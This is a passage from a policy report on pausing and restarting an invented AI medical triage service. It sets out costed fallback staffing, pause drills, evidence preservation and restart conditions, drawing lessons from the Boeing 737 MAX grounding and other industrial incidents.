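- The developer pays a fixed yearly sum towards the fallback. Charging it for each pause would give it a reason to dispute alarms.

A spare supplier is useful when the previous version would fail too. The spare needs a different model from a different company, because two triage products built on Fable 5 would both have lost it during its 19-day suspension. It also needs its own audit, separate hosting if possible, and a share of real patients to keep its connections to hospitals and booking systems working.

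Suppose the invented service buys a spare that misses 6% of emergencies and routes 5% of contacts to it. Those contacts include 100 emergencies a day, and the spare misses one more of them each day than the main system would, or 365 more a year. If the main system failed completely, the spare would miss 120 emergencies a day, compared with 444 under a full halt with 400 nurses. The spare therefore prevents more missed emergencies than it causes only if it replaces a full halt for more than about a day a year. A spare as accurate as the main system would add expense but no extra missed emergencies.

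### What standby staff cost

Health services buy AI triage partly to save staff time, so a finance director may object that paying nurses to stand by cancels the saving. That is true of one kind of fallback. Suppose a nurse shift in the invented service costs £300 and the AI system costs £1 per contact.

| Arrangement (invented service) | Cost a day | Saving compared with nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
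| Nurses handle every contact (1,333 shifts) | £400,000 | None |
| AI system with no nurses | £50,000 | £350,000 |
| AI system and 400 nurses | £170,000 | £230,000 |
| AI system, 400 nurses and 730 more on call | £192,000 | £208,000 |
| AI system and 1,130 nurses on shift | £389,000 | £11,000 |

Keeping 1,130 nurses on shift would use up almost the whole saving, and most of them would have little to do. The arrangement with 730 on call saves about half of the original staffing cost. The on-call nurses work elsewhere in the health service and receive £30 a day for agreeing to come in. They would earn full pay during a pause, and their usual work would suffer, so the true cost is somewhat higher.

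The reserves would also take hours to arrive. Until then, a full halt would lead to about 18 missed emergencies an hour, compared with about 4 if the 400 nurses on duty took the riskiest contacts and the AI system kept the rest. Unless the system is too dangerous to leave running at all, the operator should restrict it first and halt it only when the reserves are in place.

The 400 nurses on duty need not be idle either. The follow-up calls used to measure the miss rate take 44 shifts a day, and unaided practice takes 80. The other nurses can handle difficult cases that the AI system passes on, or read a random sample of its conversations. Most of this work can wait during a pause, but the follow-up calls should continue because they show whether patients are still coming to harm. Keeping those 44 nurses on the calls during a full halt would raise missed emergencies from 444 to about 461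 a day.

A harder version of the objection is that the £120,000 a day spent on 400 nurses could save more lives elsewhere, for example in ambulances, and that may be true in a year when nothing goes wrong. But without nurses, the invented service would have nobody to confirm the AI system's advice or take over risky cases, and the operator would lose much of its ability to discover faults. A full halt would then lead to 600 missed emergencies a day. Each nurse shift prevents about 0.4 of them.

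The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises buyers to work out the total cost of ownership before they choose a product. For triage, that total should include the fallback. The business case for the invented service should therefore show a saving of £208,000 a day, not £350,000. If a product is worth buying only at the higher figure, the health service can't afford to run it safely.

Budget cuts could still remove the nurses a few at a time after the purchase. The regulator could treat the minimum of 400 shifts the way a reactor's licence treats diesel generators. If the rota fell below the minimum, the operator would have a fixed time, perhaps a week, to fill the gap. After that, it would have to reduce how many contacts the AI system handles until the remaining nurses could support the service.

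## Rehearsing the pause and deciding when to restart

Even with 400 nurse shifts on the rota, the invented triage service could fail to switch to nurses when it needs to, because the duty clinician may not answer the phone or the handover software may drop conversations. Drills can reveal these problems while the AI system is working and can take patients back. They should include the restart, because an operator that has practised only stopping will have to work out under pressure how to restart.

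### Four drills

The drills run from safest to most realistic, and the service should pass each one before the next begins. The escalation plan already sets the one-hour limit on a pause decision. The other limits in the table are suggestions, and the operator should set its own before the drill begins.

| Drill (invented service) | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Time to decide | No decision within an hour, or two people who each think the decision is theirs |
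| Technical stop in a test copy | Time to halt; conversations and records lost | More than 15 minutes to halt, any loss, or a previous version that fails the standard test |
| Live pause in one region | Time to halt; share of contacts answered within ten minutes; missed emergencies | Under 95% answered, or an emergency missed because of the handover |
| Unannounced drill | All of these, timed from the first alarm | Any limit above exceeded, or a share answered more than ten points below the announced drill |

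In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a pause work through a scripted fault together. For example, the running total of missed emergencies might reach its restriction level on a Friday evening, while the developer blames a hard winter and the medical director is on a flight. The organiser releases each fact when the participants would learn it in a real incident.

To rehearse the technical stop, engineers run simulated conversations through a copy of the system at the full rate of about 2,000 an hour. They halt the copy, restore the previous version and then restart the current one. They also check for anything still running elsewhere, such as appointment reminders.

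The live pause could take place in a region with 5% of the traffic, at an hour when demand is half the average. About 52 people an hour would make contact, and 11 nurses could handle them. The AI system would stay ready to take back anyone who had waited too long. In two hours the nurses would see about four emergencies, too few to measure a miss rate. Even nurses who missed 20% of emergencies would have a 41% chance of missing none of the four. The operator should add staff who play patients with known conditions, phone all the real patients afterwards, and pool the results of several drills.

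A live drill carries some risk. If a tenth of callers failed to get through, and 30% of the emergencies among them went without timely care, about one drill in eight would cause a missed emergency. The faulty update causes 2.5 additional missed emergencies an hour, so shortening one real response by an hour would prevent as many as about 20 drills would cause. A successful drill at a quiet hour is weak evidence that the pause would work on a Monday morning. If demand were twice the average and staffing were the same at every hour, the 400 shifts would cover 15% of contacts instead of 30%. Later drills should move to busier hours.

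The auditor picks the time of the unannounced drill and sends the alarm through the normal channel. Only an observer and the region's emergency departments know about it. If the duty clinician orders a national pause, the observer reveals that it is a drill and limits the halt to the chosen region.

### Whether rehearsals improve performance

There is little direct evidence for pause drills in health care. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* recommends planning for investigation, rollback and learning across sites, but reports no drill results. Experience in other industries supports rehearsal more strongly for finding flaws in a plan than for getting people to carry it out.

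The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good example. A faulty sensor can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. On the advice of outside experts, the FAA considered letting pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. According to the FAA (2020), six pilots tried this in 42 simulator test cases. They eventually reached the right breaker, but could not do so while properly strapped in or without neglecting their main duties, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created other hazards that were hard to notice. The FAA rejected the procedure. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed the problem, because everyone could have agreed that pulling a breaker was simple without trying it.

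The evidence that practice changes behaviour is weaker. Pilots train to abandon unstable landings and still rarely do so. Organisations can also forget what they learned from an incident. In 2013, smoke led passengers to climb out of a train at Holland Park, a London Underground station. Ten years later, about 100 passengers evacuated themselves from a train at Clapham Common, another Underground station. Perez reports that investigators saw a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor. A drill therefore needs the same follow-up as an audit, with a named person, a deadline and a repeat test for each fault it reveals.

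### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

#### The evidence for stopping

Nine days after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA ordered pilots to use a revised procedure if the aircraft's nose-down control malfunctioned, but it did not yet ground the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, and the FAA later concluded from flight data that neither crew had been able to manage the effects of the sensor failure.

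China grounded the MAX on 11 March and Europe on 12 March. The FAA let the jets keep flying, saying it had no data to show they were unsafe, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. On 13 March the FAA received physical evidence that the Ethiopian aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, the software that could push the nose down. Refined satellite tracking also showed similarities between the two flights.

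The FAA cited only the "possibility of a shared cause" in its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Aircraft in the air could complete their next planned landing but could not take off again. The order set no return date and remained in force until the FAA rescinded or changed it. The absence of a MAX crash in the two days between the Chinese and American decisions does not show that waiting was safe.

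#### The required fixes

The FAA identified seven problems.

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could push the nose down again and again | It can act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle |
| Repeated commands could leave pilots unable to recover with the control column alone | A limit preserves enough control for the pilots |
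| Crews could not manage the failure and its many effects | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |
| A very rare computer fault required a quick reaction from the pilot | The flight computers check each other and shut down wrong commands |
| A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor without noticing | An independent check after repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft before its return |

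The computer fault emerged from a wider safety review during the grounding. Boeing also found that some wiring did not meet separation rules and had to change it. Operators who halt a service for one fault should expect to find others when they investigate.

#### Who validated them

The FAA made every decision on the MCAS changes itself, instead of leaving some to Boeing's authorised employees. More than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours on the work. A technical advisory board with members from the FAA, NASA and the US Air Force reviewed Boeing's proposals. None of its members had taken part in the original certification. The FAA evaluated the pilot training jointly with regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe, who each made their own decision about the aircraft.

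The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the order of the main checks. Tests of how the software handled failures began in 2019 and finished in August 2020. The certification flights took place in the week of 29 June 2020, and the final software audit ended in September. The FAA approved the design on 17 November and lifted the 20-month grounding the next day.

The validation still depended heavily on Boeing. The FAA carried out about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests, and analysed more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing. An auditor should likewise be able to use the developer's results for triage, but should choose and run the decisive tests itself.

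#### A conditional return

After the order was lifted, airlines still had to modify each aircraft and train its pilots before returning it to service, and FAA inspectors individually reviewed newly built aircraft. Some rules became stricter than before the grounding. For example, airlines could no longer carry passengers with one of the two flight computers out of service. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020) reported that Boeing would monitor every MAX flight from a 24-hour control centre.

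The Ethiopian investigation was still open when the MAX returned to service, but by then the FAA had a detailed account of how the software and sensor had contributed to both crashes.

### The Boeing 787, 2013

In the 787 case, which Perez compares with the MAX, the FAA knew less about the cause when it allowed flights to resume. Investigators could not yet explain why two lithium-ion batteries had failed. Boeing's modification included a sealed steel enclosure that vented smoke and gas outside the aircraft, so that a battery could fail again without endangering the flight.

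The 787's approach works only if the safeguard protects people whatever the cause turns out to be. Wrong medical advice has no safeguard like the 787's steel box. The closest is a nurse who takes over the riskiest contacts, and that protects only the patients the nurse sees.

### Keeping a halted system safe

The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic shows how a stopped system can become dangerous again. On the evening of 5 July 2013, the engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes supplied by a locomotive. Firefighters later shut that locomotive down, the air pressure slowly leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll.

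Perez notes that Canada's response concerned how to secure a train after it has stopped. Railways had to keep unauthorised people out of unattended locomotives and remove the lever that sets the direction of travel. They could no longer leave a locomotive unattended on a main track with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

A halted triage system also needs someone in charge. That person should know every job the software does besides answering patients, and check each hour that someone is doing those jobs. A printed list of promised calls would serve as a backup if the software that normally maintains the list goes down. Nobody should be able to restart or alter the system without a second person's approval.

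#### Preserving the evidence

Perez warns that cutting power can corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what went wrong. Few rules address this problem. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require preserving a model's weights and automatic operating records. A Chinese measure on human-like AI services requires providers to store the records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat.

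The triage operator should stop new conversations first, because every hour of delay puts more people at risk. It should then copy the evidence before anyone installs an earlier version. The copy should include the release, its instructions and filter settings, the incoming data, the conversations, and staff messages about the alarm. The supplier should keep the exact model it was running. The auditor should hold a second copy of the evidence, so that nobody working on the repair can alter the only record.

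These records also help find patients who are still in danger. After ten days of the faulty update, the invented service would have told about 480,000 people that they did not have an emergency. Phoning them all would take 400 nurses about 11 days. To reach those most at risk sooner, engineers could run the saved conversations through the previous version, and nurses could first call the people whose advice differs between the two versions. This should find many of the 600 additional missed emergencies, though not all, because the previous version might have asked different questions. A text message could tell everyone else when to seek help. This work should start on the day of the halt, whatever happens to the software.

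### A restart checklist

The AI rules that Perez surveyed leave restart conditions largely open, so the table suggests some for the invented service.

| Condition | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Cause found or hazard removed | The developer can reproduce the fault and make it disappear, or a tested safeguard protects patients whatever the cause |
| Fix tested by someone other than its author | The auditor runs the whole system on about 850 emergency cases that the developer has not seen |
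| Staged return with tighter triggers | Written limits for each stage, and a fallback that stays staffed throughout |
| Backlog cleared | No unanswered contacts or overdue calls, and a completed search for wrongly reassured patients |
| Findings published | Notice to other operators of the same version on the day of the finding, and a public report within 30 days |

The operator's authorised senior clinician would sign the checklist, and the regulator would also have to approve it after the most serious faults. Publication should not delay a safe restart. The FAA invited public comments on the MAX's design changes and pilot training before lifting the grounding, but a health service relying on a weak fallback may not be able to wait weeks, so it could publish the short version first.

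The first stage could give the repaired system 10% of contacts, including about 200 emergencies a day. The service's normal follow-up of 5,000 people a day would then cover every patient the system handled. If the fault remained, it would cause six additional missed emergencies a day instead of 60, and the monitoring chart would detect it as quickly as at full scale. Lowering the restriction trigger from 5 to 3 would shorten the average delay after results start to arrive from three days to about two. It would also cause a false alarm about every two weeks, which is acceptable during a short return.

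Results take seven days to arrive, so this stage should last about two weeks. If the previous version is handling the other 90% of contacts, patients lose little by waiting. They lose more when the fallback is poor.

### Restarting when the cause remains unknown

Suppose the invented service's miss rate rises to 8%, the previous version is unavailable, and engineers cannot reproduce the fault. Fixed rules are handling every contact and missing 120 emergencies a day. The AI system would miss 100 if the fault has gone and 160 if it remains. If *p* is the probability that the fault remains, the expected number after a full restart is:

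100 + 60*p*

This is below 120 only if *p* is less than a third. Changing some settings and seeing what looks like an improvement would hardly justify that much confidence.

A restricted restart is easier to defend. If nurses took the riskiest 30% of contacts, missed emergencies would be about 86 a day without the fault and 104 with it, both fewer than under the fixed rules. The operator could therefore restart in this mode before it knew the cause, provided it first confirmed that the sorting questions worked and that nurses were available.

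The weakness of this mode is that it assumes the fault will not get worse. An unexplained fault might spread to other kinds of case, so the mode needs daily test cases and an expiry date. If the system has failed in a way that nobody can measure or limit, the operator should stay on the fallback.

### Pressure to restart early

During a pause, calling in the 730 on-call nurses would cost the invented service about £197,000 a day beyond their standby pay. The developer would also have a commercial interest in restarting early. Some of the pressure to restart would be legitimate, since a poor fallback harms patients too.

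The MAX shows the danger of accepting the first repair. In March 2019, FAA evaluators tested an early version of the new software and provisionally decided that pilots needed ground training but no flight training. Boeing then had to change the software several times. For the final version, the FAA and its foreign partners required simulator training as well. If the MAX had returned to service early, pilots would have flown it without simulator training, and probably without the cross-check between the flight computers.

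Like the FAA, a triage operator should set conditions for return and avoid announcing a date. If managers have promised hospitals that the app will be back on Monday and it fails a test on Sunday, someone will try to explain away the embarrassing result. The auditor should record any disagreement about the evidence.

The clinician who signs the restart should also have to justify each further day of the pause by comparing the missed emergencies expected under the fallback with those expected after a restricted restart. Otherwise managers could default to staying paused, because they are more likely to be blamed for restarting a faulty system than for leaving patients on a worse fallback.
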